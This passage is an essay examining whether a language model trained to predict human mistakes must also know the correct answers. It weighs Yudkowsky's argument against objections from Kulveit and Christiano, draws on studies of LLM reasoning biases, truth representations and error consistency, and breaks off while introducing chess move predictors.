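Yudkowsky wrote his post against the idea that a language model can't become more capable than the people whose text it learns from. Human mistakes are only one of his examples of how predicting a text can take abilities that its writer never needed. Another is a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The writer can easily make such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a predictor sees the product first and would have to factor it, which is much harder.

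For mistakes, one can spell out the argument like this:

1. Training rewards a predictor for giving high probability to the mistakes people actually make.
2. Which mistake occurs depends on the person and the question, so the predictor has to tell who will go wrong and where.
3. Telling this takes an outside view of the person, and an outside view includes the correct answer.

If all three premises hold, a good enough predictor has the correct answer. Yudkowsky asserts the first and comes close to the second when he describes an outside mind that knows you well enough to predict which errors you'll make. He doesn't say that this mind must also know the right answers, and the conclusion depends on that claim. It is natural to add because the people who are best at predicting pupils' mistakes are mostly teachers.

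The claim that predicting mistakes requires knowing the truth is false in general, since the child's own rule is enough to predict 63. Training rewards finding the correct answer in the list of primes because that answer comes next in the text. The list is therefore a poor guide to the child's homework, where the wrong answer comes next.

### What the actress shows

Yudkowsky's actress plays a person's errors without being equally prone to them. The example is a good reply to anyone who concludes that a model can't subtract because it wrote 63. But it shows only that perfect mimicry is compatible with knowing the correct answer. Another child who never borrows could produce the same wrong answers without knowing the correct ones, and an observer couldn't tell the child's answers from the actress's.

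In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give her the harder job of predicting each drunk in a bar individually. Getting drunk herself would make her worse at this, because she might confuse a drunk Alice with a drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober.

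This goes further than the original example because it gives a reason why a predictor of many people would not share their condition. But that reason depends on drunkenness impairing everything at once, whereas the smaller-from-larger rule affects only subtraction. A model can apply that rule to one child's homework and a different rule to the next child's without any wider impairment. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that simulating a process is sometimes the best practical way to predict it, and add that the simulation doesn't usually turn the predictor into the thing it predicts. An actress who follows the child's rule only while playing the child is simulating the child in this way, and she doesn't need to know that the correct answer is 57.

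### Mistakes that aren't worth predicting

Some mistakes give a predictor almost nothing to learn. Yudkowsky imagines a person making up nonsense words, and a mind powerful enough to assign a 20% probability to the next one being "mongo". He says GPTs are not at this level. Kulveit replied that such a mind would be more like a god than any system with limited resources. A limited system would do better to use its effort elsewhere, especially when what follows is labelled as random.

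Slips are a milder case. Suppose a pupil who can subtract slips on 5% of problems, and nothing on the page shows which ones. The best prediction for 182 − 125 then gives 57 a probability of 0.95 and spreads the remaining 0.05 over other numbers. Making this prediction requires the correct answer, but mainly for the 95% of problems the pupil gets right. Knowing the correct answer may also help a little in predicting the slips, if they tend to be close to it.

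Kulveit is right that training puts little pressure on a model to predict individual slips, but the people who make slips usually answer correctly. His objection matters more for misconceptions, where he thinks the easiest way to predict the error is often to emulate the process behind it.

### A hard task and a mediocre score

Paul Christiano, another researcher on AI alignment, questioned how much follows from the difficulty of the task. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, he described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program trained on it might win only a third of its games, as anyone can by choosing at random, and the difficulty of perfect play would be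 an odd reason to be impressed by that program.

The same holds if the program has to predict the opponent's move. A program that guesses blindly has an average loss of ln 3, or about 1.10, while one that breaks the code has a loss of zero. Training would reward breaking the code, but the first few steps towards breaking it probably wouldn't reduce the loss, so training may have no way to get from guessing to code-breaking.

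Christiano's point undermines the inference that a trained model can tell who will go wrong and where because predicting mistakes requires it. The model has to do this only as well as its actual loss requires. The objection matters little for subtraction, because working out 57 takes only a few steps. It matters more when the correct answer is hard to find. A model could become quite good at predicting doctors' misdiagnoses of a rare disease by learning what doctors usually conclude from the symptoms, without ever being able to diagnose the disease itself.

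Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *via* that prediction. His test asks a model for the outcome of a news story, then asks it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the model answers better the second way, some of its ability comes from copying human steps. One could run the same test on 182 − 125. A model might give the correct answer, 57, only when it predicts a careful pupil's written working, including the borrowing. It would then know the answer in the weak sense of giving it under another prompt, but it wouldn't have had 57 available for an outside view of the child who wrote 63.

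Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that a nearly perfect predictor would be intelligent in order to predict, and would have little need to copy human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before predictors became that good, so he still considered it an empirical question which kind of thinking a real model does.

### The optimum or the direction of training

About a year later, LessWrong, a forum where Yudkowsky had also published the post, reviewed its posts from 2023. In that review, Kulveit wrote that the post reached a correct conclusion by invalid reasoning. He objected to a comparison near the end, where Yudkowsky calls it a mathematical truth that the models' training task is harder than being a human, and infers that the models probably don't think as humans do.

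Another commenter thought that Kulveit had misread the post as being about the lowest possible loss. The commenter took it to be about the direction in which training pushes a model that is already about as capable as a human, and Yudkowsky agreed in substance. On this reading, as long as some text is still too hard for the model to predict, training pushes it towards greater ability, whether or not it ever gets near the lowest possible loss. A third participant accused the post of defending a modest claim (the training task is prediction) while presenting it as a bold one (the trained model is a predictor and not an imitator).

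Reading the post as being about the direction of training is fairer to Yudkowsky, and it largely answers Christiano's objection. It also makes the claim about mistakes easier to check, because one can ask which way training pushes the probability of 57. Language models give each possible answer a score and turn the scores into probabilities. The loss then pushes an answer's score up or down in proportion to this difference:

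(how often the answer really follows) − (the probability the model gives it)

If all the homework comes from children who never borrow, the correct answer, 57, never follows "182 − 125 =", so training lowers its probability until it reaches zero. Training can raise that probability only if some of the writers get the problem right.

### The argument from a mixed population

The strongest version of the argument starts from a mixed population, in which some people give the correct answer and others the mistaken one. The mathematics is standard, and *Transcendence* (2024), a paper on how models can outperform the people they learn from, uses the same set-up.

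Suppose there are k groups of writers. Group i makes up a share wᵢ of the writers and gives answer y with probability pᵢ(y). If the text has no clue about which group the writer belongs to, answer y follows the question with probability

p(y) = w₁p₁(y) + w₂p₂(y) + … + wₖpₖ(y)

A predictor that gives each answer a probability q(y) has an average loss of −Σ p(y) ln q(y). If it used p itself, its average loss would be −Σ p(y) ln p(y). The difference between the two is

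extra loss = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The extra loss is never negative. Since ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive t, Σ p(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)] is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which can't exceed 0 because the p's add up to 1 and the q's to no more than 1. The extra loss is zero only when q and p are the same, so the best prediction is the average of the groups' answers, weighted by each group's share.

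Suppose that 60% of pupils write 63 for 182 − 125, 30% write 57 and 10% write something else, which counts here as a single answer. The table compares the best predictor with one that gives 57 a probability of 1% and keeps the other two probabilities in the same ratio. The losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Answer | Share of pupils | Best predictor: probability | Loss | Predictor that neglects 57: probability | Loss |
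|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.849 | 0.16 |
| 57 | 30% | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| Something else | 10% | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.141 | 1.96 |
| Average | | | 0.90 | | 1.68 |

Neglecting the correct answer costs about 0.78 nats per question. This is a large penalty, nearly as large as the best predictor's whole loss.

To avoid it, a model has to give 57 a substantial probability even on occasions when the pupil goes on to write 63. It could have memorised both answers to a problem it has seen many times, but to produce the correct answer to a new one, it in practice has to be able to subtract. The model therefore encodes the correct answer while it predicts the mistake, rather than merely being able to give it under a different prompt. Yudkowsky's side couldn't establish this from a single child's homework.

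The penalty depends on how many people are right. If only 1% of pupils wrote 57, and the model underestimated that answer's probability by the same factor of 30, the extra loss would be about 0.024 nats, around a thirtieth as much. A model with limited capacity might well use it on something other than reducing this loss.

The shares also vary from question to question. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) allows for this by letting each writer's weight depend on the input, so the weights reflect who writes about that particular question. Experts write most of the text about some obscure topics, while many of the people who write about a popular misconception believe it.

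The derivation also assumes that the model can't identify the writer. If earlier answers on the page show that this child never borrows, the child's group gets nearly all the weight, and the best prediction gives 63 a probability close to 1. The model may still need to subtract correctly for other pages, but it doesn't need to produce 57 for this one. This weakens the example of the actress, because the better she knows the person she is playing, the less the argument from a mixed population requires her to know the correct answer.

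### A candidate without a mark

At most, the argument shows that the model must have the correct answer available as a candidate, not that the model treats it as correct.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would divide its probability equally between the two. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got 43.5% to 48.8%, depending on model size. It fell short of 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. These false rules are the closest thing in the experiment to misconceptions, and the models did not favor correct solutions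 over solutions that followed them.

Random errors gave a different result. The correct solution's share was 59% in the largest of these models, which has 86 million parameters, but the smaller ones showed no such preference. The usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, suggests a much stronger preference, because the same model passed it 87% of the time. But if wrong answers can take many forms, a model that can't predict which form will come next has to spread its probability over all of them, so the correct answer easily beats each one separately. The same could happen in a classroom. If the 60% of pupils who write 63 wrote a dozen different numbers instead, 57 would be the most common single answer, and a model could pick it without any notion of correctness.

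Krestnikov's results are mixed. In one experiment, the correct solution had the larger share, about 56%, when a single false rule affected only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share fell from about 55% to about 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer the training text would use. Overall, it seems that training fails to filter out errors with a learnable pattern, and that misconceptions are errors of that kind.

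### How cues to expertise could supply the mark

Text on the internet often contains clues to whether its writer is reliable. An answer key looks different from a child's worksheet, and writers who are right about vaccines tend to be right about other things too. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn to tell truth from falsehood by grouping writers who share such features. They suggested that truthful writers have features in common, such as a formal style or agreement with certain facts, which together form a "persona", and that the model infers the persona from the text so far, then continues as such a writer would.

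Joshi and colleagues drew some of their evidence from Alpaca, a small chatbot from 2023, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a misconception. Before Alpaca began its answer, a probe could partly predict from its activations for the question whether the answer would be true. The probe's score peaked at about 65%, which was better than chance but far from reliable. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe may have picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

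In a more striking experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that had no facts in common with them. The proportion of true answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it. Alpaca can't have learned the facts it needed from the true answers, so it probably had many of them already and changed which kind of writer it was imitating. Part of the gain may have come from learning to answer "no", which is often the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question. On a separate set of misconceptions, the proportion rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

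Joshi and colleagues then created synthetic data in which they controlled which agents were right. They invented arithmetic operators and randomly gave each a "true" and a "false" meaning. For instance, if an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, applying it to 3 and 2 gave a true answer of 5 and a false answer of 1. Each equation named the agent who wrote it. In one version of the training data, some agents were mostly right about every operator and others were mostly wrong. In the other version, each agent was right about a different set of operators.

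The researchers tested whether a small model trained on these equations could predict agents' answers for an operator that did not appear with those agents in its training data. In the first version, the model predicted that the reliable agent would be right and the unreliable one would be wrong. In the second, there was no clear pattern, and the model predicted that even the most truthful agent tested would be wrong, because the most similar agent in the training data was wrong about that operator.

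Joshi and colleagues also looked for both answers inside the first model. Depending on the agent, probes recovered the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96%, far better than they recovered the answer to an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then selects one to suit the agent. The true answer was present even when the model was predicting an agent who was usually wrong, which seems to support Yudkowsky's side. But no agent in the data was completely unreliable. Even the untruthful ones could be right up to a fifth of the time, so the best prediction for them gave some probability to the true answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would also compute the true answer for an agent who is always wrong in the same way.

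In the experiment by Joshi and colleagues, the persona marks which agents go together. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so nothing in the arithmetic favoured those meanings. If they had swapped the labels "true" and "false", the model would have learned exactly the same thing. On real text, the corresponding group may be the writers who sound like an encyclopaedia, and what they say is usually but not always true.

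A follow-up removed the cues of style and identity. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, started from the observation that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They trained tiny models on pairs of facts. In a proportion ρ of the pairs both facts were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of pair it is reading can predict the second one better. With many possible answers, the saving is

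−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

This is 0.69 nats when half the pairs are correct and about 0.06 when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to separate true from false. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the separation appeared suddenly after about 7,500.

Ravfogel and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text. After two false sentences, the probability it assigned to the correct answer to the next question was about a quarter of what it was after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false tended to raise that probability again.

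This explains how a predictor could learn to distinguish true from false without labelled text. However, in these experiments "true" means the most frequent answer in the training data, and the false answers are random. In the classroom where 60% of pupils mistakenly write 63, that answer would count as true by this definition. To identify 57 as correct, the model would need another clue, such as a link between the pupils who write 57 and writers who are reliable about other things.

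### Where no writer knows the truth

The argument from a mixed population fails when nobody in the population is right. The best probability for the correct answer is then zero, so a model that discovered the truth and gave it some probability would be penalised. The persona account doesn't help either. Joshi and colleagues note that, on their hypothesis, models couldn't generalise to contexts where the training data contains no true statements.

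An important exception arises when people write down facts they can't explain. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another page from Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws of their motion. Suppose a model knew only texts from before 1601 and had to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Training would reward it for learning how Mars really moves, even though Brahe didn't know.

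But suppose the same model had to predict what astronomers of the time wrote about the shape of the planets' paths. They built those paths out of circles, and Kepler didn't publish his ellipses until 1609, so training would reward the model for answering with circles. The model might learn something close to the true motion from the journal, but training would not reward it for mentioning that motion when predicting the astronomers' theories. It also might not find the law at all. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

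## The argument that shared shortcuts are enough

Kulveit's side of the dispute starts from how people come to make their mistakes. Put as premises, the argument is:

1. A person's systematic errors come from a shortcut or a limit. A child takes the smaller digit from the larger, and a hurried chess player doesn't look far enough ahead.
2. A learning system can acquire the same shortcut or limit.
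3. A system that runs the same shortcut makes the same errors in the same places.

If so, a system can predict people's errors without having the correct answers. All three premises are plausible for the child who writes 63 for 182 − 125. But Kulveit's claim covers systematic errors in general, and outside arithmetic the last two premises need evidence.

In his comment under Yudkowsky's post, Kulveit gives a reason to expect people and models to share shortcuts. Human brains predict their next sensory input, among other things, so they face a similar kind of problem to language models, and both have limited resources for solving it. A rule that saves resources and works well enough for one may do the same for the other. (The child's rule, for instance, takes less space to store than correct subtraction.) But Kulveit doesn't think this has to happen, because brains and models have different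 designs and limits, which he writes can lead a model either to think as a person would or to predict the person in a very non-human way.

Christiano distinguishes thinking done *in order to* predict a person from thinking done *via* that prediction. He had useful reasoning in mind, but copying unsound steps should work the same way. A model that copies the child's steps is thinking via the prediction, and it writes 63 for the same reason the child does. The model also has to recognize from the page that this child never borrows, which is thinking done in order to predict. That may require a lot of intelligence, but it doesn't require knowing the answer to 182 − 125. This division is probably too neat for a real model. Christiano himself doubts that language models first work out whom to simulate and then simulate that person.

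### Human errors that nobody taught

A system could learn a shortcut from people's recorded mistakes or arrive at it independently. The clearest evidence for the second possibility comes from vision. In the Rotating Snakes illusion, a still picture of colored rings seems to turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frames of a video, on footage from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. The footage contained no record of what anyone perceived.

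They then gave PredNet the same still picture twenty times in a row and had it predict the next frames. The correct prediction was the same picture again, but in the predicted frames the rings turned in the direction in which people see them turn. Control pictures with the same shapes and colors, which people don't see as moving, produced almost no rotation. The illusion appeared only after about 400,000 frames of training, ten times as many as PredNet needed to predict the motion of a real propeller. In a follow-up with 1,500 images, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) found that such networks clearly separated a group of illusions from other pictures.

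The result was less robust than it looked. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced it with a trained network from Watanabe's group, then trained ten new copies on the same footage from different random starting points. Four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted weak motion or no rotation. None of the eleven networks predicted rotation for a greyscale version of the picture, which people do see rotate, and neither did ten more networks trained on greyscale video. Networks that predicted videos better had a slight tendency to show less of the illusion.

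People also differ in what they see. In a study of an older illusion of this type, 41% of participants saw no motion, saw motion in the opposite direction, or saw the direction alternate. But individual differences can't easily explain why every network failed on the greyscale picture. PredNet shows that a system can develop a human-like error without human errors in its training data. The result is much weaker evidence that PredNet and people share a shortcut, because a shared shortcut should produce the same errors on closely related pictures.

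Language models can't provide such a clean case, because their training text is full of people's reasoning, good and bad. They do show a wider range of human-like errors. One is *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Consider these two arguments:

- All nurses sleep. Some people who sleep are left-handed. So some nurses are left-handed.
- All babies sleep. Some people who sleep are plumbers. So some babies are plumbers.

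The two arguments have the same invalid form, but people are much more likely to accept the first. In one classic experiment, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new arguments of this kind and gave them to people and to several language models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The people and all the models were more accurate when logic and believability favored the same answer. Arguments that people got wrong more often also tended to be harder for the models, even after the researchers controlled for believability, and the models were less confident on arguments that took people longer.

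The shortcut behind belief bias requires a fair amount of knowledge about nurses, babies and plumbers, but not knowledge of whether the argument is valid, which is the question the person is answering. A system could therefore reproduce people's wrong answers without representing the right ones, although most of these models were also somewhat sensitive to validity.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible origins for the bias. The models may have copied it from the people who wrote their training text, or people and models may have developed it separately because it is useful. Most of what people encounter and write about is believable, so favouring believable conclusions helps people in everyday inference and helps a model predict text. Either origin is compatible with the argument that shared shortcuts are enough, but the origin affects how far the argument extends. A copied shortcut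 should appear only where people have written down their mistakes, whereas one acquired independently could also appear elsewhere.

The models matched people less closely on a harder puzzle, the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and one must choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule. People tend to choose D and 3, the two cards that the rule mentions. The models, like the more careful human participants, did better when the rule described a realistic situation. But they chose the two mentioned cards less often than people did, and more often chose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply. Lampinen and colleagues say this may reflect different processes, though the models' particular errors also depended somewhat on the scoring method.

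### Models that outgrew the trick questions

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people subtract $1.00 from $1.10 and say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. Psychologists use puzzles like this one in the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure whether people check an answer that comes to mind quickly.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 new puzzles of three such kinds and compared people's answers with those of ten OpenAI models. The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting, such as "a lot". The table shows results for people and three later models. GPT-3-davinci-003 was the last GPT-3 model before ChatGPT.

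| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% | 4% |

So the human error appeared as the models became able to understand the puzzles, and disappeared soon afterwards. All of these models are now several generations old. Springer Nature Communities' *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, in which another research team describes its own experiments, reports the same three stages.

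Models don't outgrow all shortcuts together. In *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On a confirmation-bias test based on the Wason task, the models were more accurate than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But they still showed signs of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. (It leads many people to think that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter.)

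A model that shares a human shortcut may also be able to give the correct answer. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 50 questions that each hid a false assumption, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. GPT-3-davinci-003 went along with the assumption in 72% of them. The researchers counted an answer as this kind of error only if the model answered correctly when asked about the underlying fact separately.

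The later models are a problem for this argument, because a model that no longer takes a shortcut can't predict people's errors merely by making them itself. Suppose a predictor used one row of the table as its probabilities for a randomly chosen participant's answer. The row for people would give the lowest possible average loss. ChatGPT-3.5's row would add about 0.46 nats per question, and ChatGPT-4's row would make the loss infinite, because it assigns zero probability to the answer that most people choose.

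Using GPT-3-davinci-003's answer rates to predict people's answers works no better, with an extra loss of about 0.51 nats. The model used the shortcut too often, giving the correct answer only 5% of the time, compared with 38% for people. Sharing people's shortcut is enough to predict a person who always uses it, but not a population that gives a mix of shortcut and correct answers.

A capable model could still keep the shortcut and use it only where it helps. Training on human text rewards this, because people still write "10 cents". ChatGPT's correct answers don't show that it had lost this ability, since OpenAI had trained it further to give good answers in its own voice. When Hagendorff and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for the shortest possible answer, without any reasoning, its rate of tempting wrong answers rose from 0% to 10%, which suggests that some of the shortcut remained. To reproduce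 the error this way, a model would need a copy of the shortcut and a way to tell when a person will use it. Neither includes the correct answer to the puzzle, though a model that can easily solve the puzzle may work out the answer anyway.

### Whether the same answers come from the same reasons

The wrong answer to the famous bat-and-ball puzzle appears all over the web, so a model that says "10 cents" may be recalling it instead of taking any shortcut. Hagendorff's team and Lampinen's team both wrote new items for this reason. New items rule out recall of the exact puzzle, but a model could still have learned the pattern from many similar puzzles and their wrong answers.

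*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the first study, includes a more direct test. Hagendorff and Fabi removed from each puzzle the words or numbers thought to mislead people. GPT-3 answered every bat-and-ball puzzle correctly when the phrase "more than" was removed. After changes to the other two kinds of puzzle, it answered 86% and 98% of them correctly. Hagendorff and Fabi take this as a sign that the same cues mislead people and the model.

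The first of these results may have a simpler explanation. If the bat just costs $1.00, subtraction gives the correct answer, 10 cents. GPT-3 may have subtracted every time, with or without the phrase. It would still be using the same shortcut that people use, but its success on the altered puzzles wouldn't show that it could tell the two versions apart.

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, an online essay, objects more generally that similar errors are poor evidence of similar thinking. There are many ways to get something wrong, and a model may look like an inattentive person only because it is about as good at the task. But equal ability explains similar scores better than similar answers. Two unrelated systems of equal ability should usually give different wrong answers, yet GPT-3-davinci-003 gave the tempting wrong answer more than five times as often as all other wrong answers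 combined.

A commenter under the essay suggested training a person and a network on the same artificial sequence, new to both, and checking whether they made the same errors. Any shared errors would then have to come from how they learn, since the network couldn't have copied people's mistakes. The essay's author found this interesting but doubted that comparing errors could ever settle the question without examining the internal mechanisms.

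Comparing errors item by item is at least better than comparing scores. In the experiments that Springer Nature Communities describes, the questions that were hardest for people weren't necessarily the hardest for the models, which an overall score would hide. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency*. It counts two systems as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

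κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two systems are each right on 80% of items and agree on 90% of them. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. Then

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

Each system gets 20 of 100 items wrong, and 15 of those items are the same for both, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of 1 means the systems err on exactly the same items. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when two systems are equally accurate, κ can be interpreted as the share of items on which one system copies the other, answering the rest independently. In this example, κ is about 0.69, or 69% of the items.

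Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and to sixteen image-recognition networks. The networks agreed with one another more than people did, but their consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Five years later, *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on distorted images, reported values between 0.15 and 0.45 for newer models.

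Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent chatbots, on 80 black silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four of them named the objects more accurately than ten human observers did. Four of the 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were as consistent with people as people are with one another. The other 30 were less consistent, but half of them reached at least 78% of the human level. Many models that are more accurate than people therefore still tend to fail on the silhouettes that people find hard. This could be because the models share a shortcut with people, or because some silhouettes are hard for anyone to recognize.

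Error consistency (κ) depends on accuracy. If one system is right on 80% of items and another on 98%, κ can't exceed about 0.15, even when the better system errs only where the other one does. Klein and colleagues show that κ is exactly 0 if one system makes no errors and the other makes some, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that a model's consistency with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. Athreya and Malladi say that their findings are not an artefact of this kind, because accuracy leaves κ free to vary, but it can vary only within limits that narrow as the model's accuracy moves away from people's. The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found that the margin of uncertainty can span 0.2 even with 400 items, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences between models on 80 silhouettes.

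More fundamentally, κ depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If one child always takes the smaller digit from the larger and another gives up whenever a problem needs borrowing, they get the same problems wrong and κ is 1, even though the first writes a wrong number and the second writes nothing. To tell whether two systems share a misconception, a researcher also needs to check whether they give the same wrong answers.

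Even that wouldn't show that they work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues compare Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different methods but always produce the same result. They conclude that two systems with the same strategy should make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove a shared strategy.

### How people predict other people's errors

Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about a human version of this question. According to *simulation theory*, whose prominent defenders include the philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, people predict others by using their own minds as a model. They imagine having the other person's beliefs and wishes, reason from them, and take the result as their prediction. According to the rival view, often called the *theory theory*, people rely on a largely unconscious theory of how minds work, much as they have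 a rough everyday theory of how objects fall.

Simulation resembles Kulveit's emulation. The encyclopedia article *Simulation Theory* explains that a simulation can succeed without any theory if it starts from the same state as the other person and runs through a similar process. Someone who simulates another person this way should also reproduce that person's errors, if both minds have the same weaknesses.

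Critics of simulation theory reply that people often fail to predict errors they would make themselves. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, point to experiments whose results surprise nearly everyone. In one, by the psychologist Ellen Langer, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted several times as much money to part with it as people who had been given one. Most people who hear about the experiment don't expect this result, though they would presumably behave the same way. If they were using their own minds to simulate the participants, they should have predicted it.

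*Against Simulation* (Saxe, 2005) developed this into a general argument from error. People make systematic mistakes when they predict other people's thoughts, expecting others to be more rational than they really are in some situations and more biased or selfish in others. Saxe concludes that both children and adults use an intuitive theory of the mind, and that the mistakes come from faults in this theory.

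Goldman mainly replies that a simulation can run correctly on the wrong input. Someone who reads about a lottery isn't in the same state as someone who has just picked a ticket, so reading may not trigger the preference. He also points to a different kind of error, in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Simulation would produce this error if people failed to set their own knowledge aside. Jason Mitchell, a psychologist who answered Saxe in 2005, thinks the choice between simulation and theory is a false one, since people could use both. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* answers several of the examples individually and argues that simulation can explain systematic mistakes too.

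GPT-3 usually answered 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle, but Goldman's first reply implies that it might not have predicted this answer if asked what most people say. That question is a different input and might not have triggered the shortcut. His point about knowledge applies to models that no longer make the error. Having the correct answer could make such a model worse at predicting mistakes, because its own answer could influence its prediction and lead it to overestimate how often people say 5 cents.

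Jane Heal, another defender of simulation, proposed that people simulate only rational thought processes. On this view, simulation could explain how a teacher predicts a pupil's correct reasoning, but predicting 63 would require something other than simulation. Stich and Nichols, in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, call the restriction unprincipled. Kulveit's argument is incompatible with it, because the argument relies on emulating processes that go wrong.

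Heal also worried that the two theories might turn out to be the same. If one mechanism can simulate another because both work the same way, one could say the first contains an unconscious theory of the second. By that standard, a network that runs the child's rule has a theory of how the child subtracts. That theory is about the child and doesn't include the answer to 182 − 125, and an explicit theory of how the child subtracts wouldn't need to include it either.

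## Chess programs that predict amateur mistakes

### Why chess is a clean test

In chess it is fairly easy to check whether a predictor of human mistakes also has the correct answer. Computers had overtaken the best human players by about 2005, so a chess *engine*, a program that looks for the strongest move, can supply a correct answer for almost any position. Ratings measure players' skill on a single scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 0.91 per game, counting 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Websites also keep records of amateur games. Lichess, a free site, had hosted over a billion games by 2020, when its average rating was 1525, with about 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

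A chess engine's evaluation of a position is very reliable, but it isn't a proof. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoids this uncertainty by studying only positions with at most six pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from the end of the game, and a *tablebase* lists the results. A move is a *blunder* if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, assuming perfect play afterwards. Researchers who study positions with more pieces rely on an engine's estimates, and typically count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

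Chess blunders are harder to classify than subtraction errors. Some are slips, and others come from a habit, such as capturing a piece without checking what the capture exposes. The record of a game contains only the moves, so nobody can tell from it which blunders are misconceptions.

### Predicting moves without search

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict people's moves. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Engines normally *search*, playing out possible continuations before choosing a move. Maia takes the position and the last few moves and outputs the move it rates most probable, without searching.

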